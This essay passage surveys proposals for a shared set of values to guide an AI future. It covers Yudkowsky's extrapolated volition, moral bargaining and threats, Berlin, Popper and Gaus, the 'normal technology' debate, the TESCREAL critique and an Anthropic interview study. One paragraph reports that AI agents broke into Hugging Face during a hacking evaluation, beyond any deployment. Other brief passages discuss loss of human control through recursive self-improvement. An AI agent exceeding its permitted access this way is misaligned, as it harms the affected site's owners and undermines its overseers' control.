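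The AI would need much more coherence to do something than to prevent something, because an instruction can steer everyone into a small part of the future, while a veto only rules out a small part. Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

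If the AI found no coherence, it would leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might turn out not to want anything in this sense. He would let the programmers try again with a slightly different definition, for example by extrapolating further. He suggested a limit of three attempts so that they could not keep changing the definition until they liked the answer.

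He revised part of the proposal within two days of writing it. He saw the extrapolation as only a first step, in which humanity would choose its replacement, perhaps a constitution or a different kind of AI. Strict requirements for agreement might make that first step too hard to replace, so he made the rules on coherence optional. A strong enough majority could then rewrite the whole procedure. He also accepted that minorities might lose badly, since if 80 per cent of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be deciding for humanity.

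Yudkowsky's best argument is that enemies could accept the same procedure. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers about to build a superintelligence and afraid of making a mistake. They ask what they would advise an atheist American Jew in their place. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't. But they could advise him to distrust his present opinions and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, and he could give them the same advice.

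The programmers would accept this partly because they expect better-informed people to embrace Islam, while he presumably expects such people to lose their religion. They can't both be right, and whoever turned out to be wrong would have a strong reason to reject the result, so their agreement might last only until the AI announced it.

### Which version of a person counts

The values of Hannah, the 14-year-old who has never left her religious community, would be hard to extrapolate. A model could extrapolate them through fifty years of study with the community's scholars, or through fifty years in a university town. Both versions of Hannah would know more and have thought for longer, but the first might be devout and the second an atheist. Adding that she should grow up further together with other people doesn't help, because the result depends on which people. Her elders would say the town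 had corrupted the second Hannah, while her friends in the town would say the first had never had a chance to think for herself.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the theory behind such proposals, which is that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. He had roughly held this view himself, but he sees three problems with it. The theory risks being circular, because if your idealised self decides what counts as ideal, somebody must already have decided which self that is. It may give no definite answer, because many reasonable ways of idealising you lead to different values. It also encourages passivity, because if you keep asking what you would eventually think, you may never decide who to be. Carlsmith concludes that people can give their various imagined selves more or less authority, but that none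 of these selves has a special right to make the final decision.

Yudkowsky had seen versions of these problems and worried less about them. To avoid the circle, he would start with people's present idea of wisdom and improve it step by step. To limit the passivity, he wanted the AI to provide emergency help and leave people to work out their own philosophy. He recognised that different starting definitions might lead to different results, but he did not mind as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. This last answer is the least satisfying, because a future could be very pleasant for most people even if Hannah's community had died out, and her elders would mind a great deal whether one programmer's choice of definition had caused that.

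### Checking the answer

Even with an agreed definition, people would struggle to tell whether the AI had applied it correctly. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and could only approve or reject it. But an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have found much of it shocking, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky was sure that something about a good future would horrify us too. A horrified judge could not tell whether the AI had made a moral mistake or corrected one of ours.

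Engineers could test the system on small predictions, such as what a thousand people will think about euthanasia after a month of reading. A good score would be encouraging, but it would not show that the system could predict what those people would think after a thousand years, because nobody can run that test.

People also could not rely on the AI to explain itself. Yudkowsky guessed that seeing the system's reasoning would harm people, because they might stop thinking for themselves. Someone who believes that rulers owe citizens reasons would find this very hard to accept, especially from a ruler that nobody elected.

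### Would reflection bring people together?

Yudkowsky had some reason to expect coherence, since many disputes rest on factual mistakes or careless reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, because enemies hate each other, while the goodwill of people such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to expect less agreement. People with very different values now agree that health and wealth are important, partly because both help with almost any goal. Better technology could end this agreement by letting people pursue their goals more directly. For example, someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might want to create minds in a state of uniform bliss, while someone who thinks that well-being consists in getting what you want might see little value in minds with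 hardly any wants. Forethought compares people today to walkers who started at the same spot and have gone only ten metres. They are still close together, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction would leave them far apart.

The spread of liberal values may not be a good guide to the future. It might owe a lot to who won the Second World War and the Cold War, or to the needs of industrial economies, and neither influence has to continue once AI does most of the work. Outside pressure can also change what people believe. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many groups also won better treatment by campaigning for it, so past progress may not extend to animals such as chickens, which can't campaign.

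Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual errors, but people may not want advice about their values. For example, someone choosing a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after centuries of reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead. Most people would still buy the present. If there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, AI might discover them, but few people might want to act on them. If there are no such truths, Forethought sees little reason to expect people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways to reach the same values.

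Close agreement might still not be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. They argue that even this future could lose most of its possible value through one mistake that nobody living in it notices, such as treating digital minds, which run on computers, as property.

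Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument depends partly on how the parts of a good future combine, and they suggest multiplying them. In a simple model with five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, a future that scores 80 per cent on each is worth only 33 per cent of the maximum, and a zero on any factor makes the whole future worthless. Averaging the scores instead would give 80 per cent both to that future and to one with four perfect scores and a zero. They are probably right that some flaws spoil everything else, as when a happy society depends on slaves, but it is less clear that a lack of diversity does.

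Scale matters even more on some views. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so for someone who values every galaxy's worth of good lives equally, a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views on which this loss hardly matters, but they find most of them less plausible. They recognise that their conclusion is uncomfortable. If they are right, a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction can be better than a guaranteed future that seems wonderful. Most people would surely refuse that gamble, which suggests that they are more easily satisfied than the theory implies.

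Forethought also considers a much harder target than agreement on a list. It doubts that most people will discover the correct moral view and act on it closely enough to achieve most of what the future could offer. People could fail at that and still agree that nobody should seize power by force. Yudkowsky guessed that extrapolated wishes would be most likely to cohere where the need for help was most obvious, and the arguments against convergence do little to weaken this more modest hope.

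### Abundance as a reason to cooperate

Bargaining can work even if people's values never converge. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could make bargaining worthwhile even for selfish people. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he coined "Paretotopia" for a range of futures in which everyone gains a great deal. The term refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off.

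Suppose two countries each own half of all wealth. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one country takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had before. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the country with the smaller share 200 times richer than it was.

Drexler assumes for illustration that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling adds the same amount. Each country can accept half of the new total or try to take 90 per cent. If the attempt fails, the country stays as rich as it was before the growth. With growth of 50 per cent, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 41 per cent. With thousandfold growth, the chance must be above 92 per cent, because half of the total already gives a country most of the satisfaction it could get from 90 per cent.

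This result depends heavily on valuing wealth logarithmically. A government that valued every extra unit of wealth equally would still gamble on thousandfold growth if the odds of success were above 56 per cent.

A later written version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) includes the condition that governments must also expect the abundance. A government that expects ordinary growth will still want its neighbour's oilfield. A country may also fear its neighbour's new wealth if that wealth can buy weapons, so Drexler hopes that AI will help design defences that are useless for attack.

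His plan would end poverty but keep people's relative positions. Billionaires would have starships, while the world's poorest would have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy someone who objects to poverty, but not someone who objects to inequality or wants to overtake the billionaires.

Drexler is wise not to rely on generosity, because great wealth has not led billionaires to give away most of what they could easily spare. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year.

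### An invented example of a good deal

Forethought extends the idea from selfish interests to moral ones. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want.

For example, suppose one party wants a comfortable human civilisation and is 99 per cent satisfied with 1 per cent of all resources. The other wants as many happy minds as possible, so its satisfaction equals its share of resources. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything, and the loser's satisfaction is zero.

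| Arrangement | Party that is easily satisfied | Party that always wants more |
|---|---|---|
| Fight, and the winner takes everything | 50% expected | 50% expected |
| Divide the resources 1 to 99 | 99% | 99% |

The deal nearly doubles what each party can expect, but only because one of them wants so little. If each party's satisfaction equalled its share, the two would add up to 100 per cent under any division. That is the same as their combined expectation from fighting, so the deal would produce no combined gain.

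The two sides might still prefer a deal, because war destroys resources. If it destroyed a fifth of them, each side could expect only 40 per cent from fighting, and both would do better with any deal that gave each between 40 and 60 per cent. That is a good reason to keep the peace, but neither side would get close to 99 per cent.

Forethought suspects that people who always want more will become more common. Once people are extremely rich, they will have satisfied their simpler wants and may turn to ones that can never be fully satisfied, such as living longer or owning more galaxies than a rival. This is a reason to strike some deals early, while many people would still be content with a modest share, but doing so would conflict with the viatopian's wish to put off large decisions.

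Two parties that always want more can still gain from trade if they want different things. One might want planets with liquid water while the other has no use for them. They could also share resources. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they might create minds that have both. Similar views can be harder to reconcile. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, so neither can offer the other much. Claudia, who cares mostly about nature, could make a better deal with either of them.

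### A parliament of moral views

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Toby Newberry and Toby Ord worked out a more formal kind of bargaining for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true, and she does what the parliament would decide. A society could use the same design by giving each moral view seats in proportion to its number of supporters.

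In the version Newberry and Ord prefer, a proposal that 40 per cent of delegates support has a 40 per cent chance of passing. This gives a majority a reason to compromise. Suppose 60 delegates care mainly about curing disease and 40 about protecting wild places. The parliament has to decide one question on each topic, and the groups disagree on both. Each group gains 10 points from winning on its main question and 1 point from winning on the other.

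Under majority rule, the 60 delegates win both votes and score 11, while the 40 score nothing. With the lottery, the larger group can expect 6.6 points and the smaller group 4.4. Both would rather agree that each group gets its way on its main question, which gives them 10 points each. If all 100 delegates then vote for this package, the lottery is certain to select it.

Somebody still has to choose the rules and allot the seats. Several impossibility theorems show that no voting rule has every property people would like. The 60 delegates would do better under majority rule than under the lottery. They might agree to the lottery before they knew how large each group would be, but they would have much less reason to agree afterwards.

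### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he loses something he values, and he would prefer a world in which Alice had never existed. People who would never make such threats are especially vulnerable, because they won't threaten back.

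Even a few threats could undo the gains from trade if people carried them out. Suppose Bob thinks that resources spent on cruelty do fifty times as much harm as the same resources could do good. If 2 per cent of all resources went to cruelty, he would think the harm outweighed all the good that the other 98 per cent could do.

The obvious remedy is to forbid threats before the bargaining starts. Forethought is not sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. Alice would lose an easy source of income, though she would have more reason to accept the ban if somebody else could threaten something she loves. Researchers have published little on how to prevent such threats, partly because they worry that writing about them will inspire people to make them.

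### Unequal power

What people get from a deal depends on what would happen without one. In the invented example, the two parties had an even chance of winning a fight. If the party that always wants more had a 99.9 per cent chance, it would expect 99.9 per cent satisfaction from fighting and would refuse to give up even 1 per cent of the resources, unless the war would destroy about that much. The other party would be too weak to insist on its needs, even though they are still modest.

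Farm animals and future generations have no power, and digital minds might have none either, so they depend on someone with power caring about them. A small minority who cared about digital minds could be enough, because they could pay everyone else to treat digital minds well, and the price might be low if good treatment cost little.

However, the minority needs something to trade. Forethought thinks trade might work even if only one person in a million holds the correct moral view, provided that power is spread widely. If a thousand people controlled everything, probably none of them would hold a view that rare, so no one could bargain for it. Majority rule can also prevent a good trade, because a majority might ban something it dislikes even if a minority values it more than anything else.

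### Values that forbid what others do

The division of 1 to 99 also assumes that neither party minds what the other does with its share, but some people would mind very much. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalists who might want to keep nearly all of the reachable universe as a nature reserve, and people so concerned about suffering that they would regard settling other stars as a catastrophe. No division of the galaxies for settlement would satisfy either group.

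The same problem could affect a disagreement that Moorhouse discusses in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026). Some people think a great future has to remain recognisably human, while others would welcome successors with radically different values. Moorhouse thinks there may be room for a trade. If the first group only wants human civilisation to continue somewhere, it could keep the Milky Way and let the others have the rest of the universe. But if its members think it would be terrible for inhuman successors to fill it, they would get one galaxy in return for allowing what they most want to prevent.

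Sometimes the other side could change its plans with little loss, for instance by leaving the most beautiful star systems alone. This works when people object to something only to a degree, but not when they think the conduct is simply wrong. An abolitionist would not have been 99 per cent satisfied with one county free of slavery, however large the county was. Before such people could bargain, they would have to agree on which conduct is nobody else's business, a question that drafters of common principles also face.

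## The view that no universal list should be sought

Some people think drafters keep running into questions like this because a universal list is the wrong thing to look for. They give three reasons: good things may conflict too deeply to fit on one list, people may know too little about the distant future to choose principles for it, and whoever writes a list may mistake their own outlook for humanity's. Someone can accept any one of these reasons and reject the others.

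### Values with no common measure

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin spent much of his career attacking the belief that every question about how to live has one right answer and that all the answers fit together. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he called a society in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent". He thought nobody could describe such a society, let alone build it.

His own view, value pluralism, is that there are many real values, which can conflict and have no common measure. The conflicts are familiar. For example, a judge can't show a burglar complete mercy and also give him exactly what he deserves. The claim that values have no common measure is more controversial. Suppose a city has to choose between cameras that would solve 200 more burglaries a year and streets where nobody tracks anyone. The councillors think hard and can't say that either is better.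 If the two were exactly equal, cameras that solved 201 burglaries would have to be better, yet most of the councillors would still hesitate. A pluralist concludes that no single scale measures both. But perhaps there is such a scale, and the councillors' judgement is too rough to detect a difference of one burglary.

Berlin did not think values were matters of taste. A modern reader can understand why Homer's heroes prized pride and early Christians prized humility, and can see that both are ways for a human being to live, even though nobody can be a model of both.

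If he is right, no one can deliver everything on a list that names liberty, fairness and safety. Ranking them would not help, because privacy should sometimes give way to safety and safety should sometimes give way to privacy. Superintelligence would not help either, since the conflict doesn't come from ignorance. Yudkowsky's AI might extrapolate humanity's wishes perfectly and still find that they can't all be satisfied. Greater wealth would remove some conflicts, since a richer country could afford both a hospital and a school, but it could not give Hannah a community closed enough to remain as it is and open enough for her to choose freely whether to stay.

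Berlin also thought the belief in a final harmony was dangerous, because people who think everlasting happiness for everyone is within reach will accept almost any sacrifice to achieve it. He complained that revolutionaries keep sacrificing people although the promised harmony has never arrived.

### The minimum that Berlin accepted

Berlin nonetheless observed in the same essay that people in different societies have agreed for long periods about much of what is right and wrong, and that a society could hardly survive without some minimum of such agreement. He wrote that few people today would defend slavery, ritual murder, torture for pleasure or profit, or a duty of children to denounce their parents. He also wanted politics to maintain an uneasy balance between values. As Philosophy Break explains, he thought a decent society depends on preventing any person or party from seizing total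 power and imposing a utopia.

His examples are all prohibitions, which largely avoid the problem he described. A government can refrain from slavery, torture and massacre at the same time, but it can't give everyone both the most liberty and the most equality. This advantage shrinks if a list also requires governments to prevent evils, because a minister who must stop every bombing may feel driven to torture a suspect.

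The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Berlin's account of pluralism contains many ambiguities, and his minimum is also somewhat imprecise. Slavery was legal in most large societies for most of recorded history, so societies can't need a ban on it to survive. Agreement on that ban is fairly recent and could be lost, which is arguably a reason to write it down.

### Popper's case against blueprints

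Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, worried more about ignorance than about conflicts between values. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he wrote during the Second World War, he compared two ways of changing society. A utopian engineer draws a blueprint of the whole society and tries to build it, while a piecemeal engineer looks for the worst evils and tries to fix them one at a time.

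Popper thought the utopian method would fail even if kind and clever people carried it out. A blueprint changes the schools, the farms and the courts at once, so if people then go hungry, nobody can tell which change caused it. The upheaval also hurts many people, and the planners have to ignore most of their complaints to keep going, so they lose the information that would reveal their mistakes. The work takes decades, and the next generation may want something else. *The Politics of Democracy*, a review from 1951, quotes Popper's conclusion that a blueprint "demands a strong centralized rule of a few".

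In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper added that no experiment can settle a dispute about ultimate ends. Engineers can test a disputed bridge design, but utopians who disagree about the ideal society have no such test, so each has a reason to use propaganda or force against the other.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper admired the critical spirit of natural science, which piecemeal reform brings into politics. For example, a health service could let software rank kidney patients in one region for a year, compare the deaths there with those elsewhere, and withdraw the software if it did worse.

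Popper had another argument for this method. People can see hunger and injustice for themselves, and the victims can describe them, but nobody has seen the ideal society. He therefore expected more people to agree with a campaign against a definite evil than with a campaign for an ideal. Although Popper rejected blueprints, supporters of common lists could borrow this argument, because it gives a good reason to think that a list of prohibitions could succeed.

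Popper welcomed bold theories but wanted reform to be slow and anti-revolutionary, as Afisi (2020) stresses in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*. This caution is hardest on people whom the present institutions treat badly. Someone they treat well can wait for the results of each small trial, but for an enslaved person in 1800, waiting meant remaining enslaved.

### Gaus and the highest mountain

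The political philosopher Gerald Gaus gave a more precise version of the argument in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictured possible societies as points in a landscape, with similar societies close together and the more just ones higher up.

People don't need an ideal if the landscape is one smooth hill, because every step uphill takes them closer to the top. If it is completely jagged, an ideal is useless, because a society very like the ideal one might still be terrible. An ideal can guide people only in a landscape between these extremes, with several peaks, where the way to the highest may first lead downhill. Even there, people can judge only societies similar to their own. Economists can estimate the effect of a change in pensions from similar changes elsewhere, but they have never observed a modern country in which nobody works for pay.

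Gaus concluded that people face what he called the Choice. They can make "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice", as quoted in *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017), or pursue an ideal that may be out of reach and may not be ideal at all.

Suppose a country scores 50 for justice, and better unemployment insurance would certainly raise it to 60. Some reformers would rather abolish paid work, which they expect to score 100. That would mean giving up the payroll taxes that fund pensions, and if the plan stalled there, the country would score only 40. The plan has a higher expected score than better insurance if its chance of success is above one in three. But the reformers may also be wrong about the ideal. If there is an even chance that life without jobs would score only 50, the plan needs a chance of success above about 57 per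 cent. Someone reluctant to risk pensions would want a higher chance still.

Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, summarises Gaus's advice as climbing the mountain you are on, since you probably can't see the highest one from there. MacAskill's lost travellers also climb, but they do so to see further. In Gaus's metaphor, height represents justice, so his climbers gain something even if the fog never lifts.

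Inviting more people would bring in more ideas but make agreement harder. Gaus thought that members of a society who all think alike notice only a narrow range of possibilities, and that members of a diverse society notice more but disagree about which to aim for.

The Choice is sometimes less stark than it sounds. Health insurance for everyone might be both a sure improvement and a step towards somebody's ideal, and people often notice a local injustice only because they have an ideal to compare it with. Gaus still hoped that people with different ideals would settle on common rules that each could live with, although few would think those rules the best possible.

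### If AI leaves time for small steps

Popper and Gaus assumed that a society would have time to try things and correct its mistakes. Many people who write about superintelligence doubt this, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think there will be time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

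They base this on how long it takes to put AI to use, not on AI progress stalling. A better model has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and then whole organisations have to change. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan described how factory owners first tried to swap their steam engines for electric generators, which did not work. They needed 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers, and better generators would have done little to shorten that time.

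If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody has to agree on the distant future now. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They favour resilience, the ability to adapt to unforeseen harms.

Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns against emergency measures. They ask for stronger justification when a measure restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal process of government. The Pro-Human ban on superintelligence would do the first two, but not the third if a legislature passed it. They also doubt that governments could enforce limits on who has advanced AI, because rivals can match a leading model within months, whereas nuclear weapons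 need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

The economic half of their argument is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that an attacker doesn't have to wait for offices to reorganise, but they also wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. That now looks too simple, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the agents did so during an evaluation of their hacking skills. No customer had deployed them for that purpose. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* replies that even new risks like these usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies than people suppose.

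A bigger challenge to their view is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. The 2025 guide says in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan had moved this qualification into his main claim, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" that happens. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects don't show that later ones will be gradual.

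The evidence so far is mixed. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics answered that Anthropic had redacted much of the data, and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster. Even if progress in the laboratory has doubled in speed, the world outside could still change slowly for decades.

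### Problems that arrive together

Small steps also face MacAskill's objection that a piecemeal reformer can't rank many huge problems at once. A dispute in late 2026 shows the difficulty. Amodei wrote on 30 November that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. The next day, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) called for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

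A reformer who takes one problem at a time can't decide between them or run a small trial. Popper's method relies on being able to undo mistakes, and no country could limit a loss of control over a superintelligence to one region or end it after a year.

The reply shows that reformers need priorities, but not that they need an ideal. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe and whether China would accept a deal, and a better description of utopia would not settle either question. A simple rule, such as dealing first with irreversible harms, would give a reformer some way to order her priorities. Popper could have accepted this rule because it concerns evils rather than ideals. But she could not use it to decide how many deaths from untreated disease to accept for a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe.

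### Whose utopia it is

Other sceptics question who is writing the principles. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue that the hopes behind AGI come from a narrow group with a troubling history. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (enhancing human beings with technology), effective altruism, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their 2024 paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal.

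Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that racist and ableist attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability while they gather power. They also object, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that AGI has no defined use. Engineers can test whether a system reads X-rays correctly, but a system meant to do everything has no specific purpose to test it against, so Gebru and Torres would rather have researchers build AI for specific tasks.

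The history is the weakest part of the case. An idea with disreputable origins can still be right, and many people who hope AI will cure malaria have never heard of Huxley. The seven movements also include fiercely opposed views, such as those of Yudkowsky and Altman, who disagree about whether anyone should be building superintelligence at all.

The complaint about the industry's outlook doesn't depend on the history. When company leaders promise an end to disease, they rarely ask who decides what counts as a disease. Many deaf people who sign think of themselves as a linguistic minority, and for them a future without deafness would mean the loss of their language. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, welcomes a book that makes a related criticism of how the AI industry thinks about intelligence. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that technology leaders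 present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe, which helps them justify drafting principles for everyone else.

African and Indigenous scholars have described what the usual lists of principles leave out. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi argues that Western thought treated rationality as what makes someone a person, and that colonisers then used this idea to treat others as less than persons. He starts instead from ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people become persons through their relationships with others. On this view, software can be unethical because it damages a community, even if it violates no individual's rights.

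In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for research on diabetes. Scientists later used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's migrations. The migration research cast doubt on the tribe's account of its origins, and in 2010 Arizona State University paid a settlement. Most lists of AI principles would protect the donors by requiring each person's consent, but a few willing donors could have revealed the same things about the rest of the tribe. The CARE principles, which a network of Indigenous researchers published in 2019, therefore give a people authority over data about it.

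Another essay, *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), by four Indigenous writers, draws on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask whether AI could belong in a circle of relationships that already includes animals and stones. A list of principles that begins by calling AI a tool would leave little room for that question.

### Better drafting

These criticisms, like the anthropologists' objection of 1947, could support a better list rather than no list. The CARE principles are themselves a common list for peoples with very different traditions. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence* position paper of 2020, which came out of workshops in Hawaii, also offers common guidelines, even though it insists that no single Indigenous perspective exists.

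In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), researchers from Britain and China gave a more general reason for hope, arguing that mistrust and misunderstanding between cultures often cause more trouble than real differences in values. Like Sunstein, they saw more hope of agreement on practical matters than on abstract ones.

Better drafting has limits, though. Somebody still chooses whom to invite, and an elder from one Lakota community does not speak for the others. An invitation can also take for granted the most important question, whether anyone should build AGI at all. People who think nobody should would concede part of their position by helping to write principles for living with it. The Pro-Human signatories avoided this problem by including a ban in their list.

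### What each argument rules out

Berlin's pluralism rules out both a complete list whose items never conflict and a fixed ranking that settles every conflict in advance. Popper and Gaus give good reasons not to use a detailed picture of a distant society as a guide. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, the case for emergency powers and for hurrying to settle the far future is weaker. But their argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes, as Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out. The criticism from Gebru, Torres and others shows that a list can't be called universal just because its drafters meant well.

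None of these arguments alone rules out a modest list of prohibitions, and some sceptics are themselves looking for common ground. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they were preparing a joint statement with the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They considered agreement on policy more important than agreement on beliefs.

One candidate for agreement is a rule that nobody may let AI develop its own successors without effective human oversight. The rule doesn't describe an ideal society or rank most values. *Iron Makes Iron* supports laws to enforce something like it worldwide, although it says fear of self-improvement has gone too far. Narayanan, who doubts that a sudden explosion of machine intelligence is near, wrote in September 2026 that full self-improvement is where human control could break down, and that regulating it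 would be better than limiting computing power. Gebru and Torres would probably find the rule too weak.

The rule might still delay a cure, and Berlin would have wanted people to admit that the delay was a real loss.

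## How far people agree when they are asked

Pollsters rarely mention losses like that one. They ask whether people want cures or want humans to stay in control of AI, but seldom ask how much of one they would give up for the other. Their results therefore need careful reading, but they are the best available evidence of what the public might accept in a list of principles.

### What Claude users hope for

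For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about AI. 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages, and Anthropic believes it is the largest interview study ever conducted. Claude conducted the interviews, asking people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later how AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued. Claude then labeled each person's transcript with one main hope and any number of worries. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

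| Main hope | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Better work, with AI handling the routine parts | 18.8% |
| Personal growth, health or emotional support | 13.7% |
| Help with organising daily life | 13.5% |
| More free time | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solving society's problems, such as disease and poverty | 9.4% |
| Starting or growing a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

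Most of these hopes are compatible. A Danish manager who gets help with scheduling takes nothing from an Indian lawyer who uses AI to learn trigonometry. Fewer than one person in ten gave the kind of answer found throughout company leaders' essays. Much of this is probably due to the wording of the question, since asking what AI would do "for you" invites a personal answer.

The follow-up questions also affected the answers. Many people first mentioned productivity, then family or leisure when Claude asked what they wanted the productivity for. In a shorter interview, more of them might have been counted in the first row of the table.

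Hopes varied by region. People in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South and Central Asia were more likely to want help starting a business, often because they had no chance of finding investors. Learning was the main hope of 14 per cent in Central Asia and 13 per cent in South Asia. In East Asia more people wanted personal growth (19 per cent) and financial independence (15 per cent), which they often linked to supporting their parents.

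People's worries also varied. The most common worldwide was unreliable answers, at 27 per cent, followed by jobs and the loss of human autonomy, at 22 per cent each. Surveillance worried 17 per cent of Western Europeans but only 7 per cent of East Asians, so a list of principles written in Brussels would probably include one on surveillance. East Asians worried more about losing the ability to think for themselves. Some worries also conflict. About 12 per cent of people complained that AI is too restricted, while 13 per cent feared misuse by criminals and other malicious users.

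These figures describe people who like AI enough to keep using it, and nearly half of them live in North America or Western Europe. In every country, Anthropic rated at least 60 per cent of interviewees as positive about AI. In a Gallup poll that Cave described in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*, only 36 per cent of Americans overall saw AI as mostly helpful. The questions differed, but a gap that large suggests Claude's users are unusually keen on AI.

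Anthropic's model, Claude, also conducted the interviews and sorted the answers. Someone who thinks the company should stop building AI may have ignored the invitation or softened that view when talking to Claude. The study is a good guide to the range of people's hopes, but it does not reliably measure how common each hope is worldwide.

### Hope and fear in the same person

Anthropic concluded that the same person often has both hopes and fears about AI, so people do not divide into optimists and pessimists. Its clearest example is emotional support. About 16 per cent of people described this as a benefit of AI, 12 per cent described emotional dependence on AI as a harm, and 22 per cent mentioned at least one. So about 6 per cent must have mentioned both, compared with the 2 per cent or so expected if the hope and the fear were unrelated.

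People who valued AI's support were more likely to mention dependence, but most of them still did not. The link between hopes and fears was weakest for money, where the hope of getting richer and the fear of losing work still appeared together at least 1.6 times as often as expected by chance.

The interview asked people for a hope and then for whatever might spoil it, which may have encouraged mixed answers. Anthropic replies that this would have affected all the pairs of hopes and fears about equally, whereas some were much more closely linked than others. That is a fair point about the differences between pairs, but the format could still have strengthened the link in every pair.

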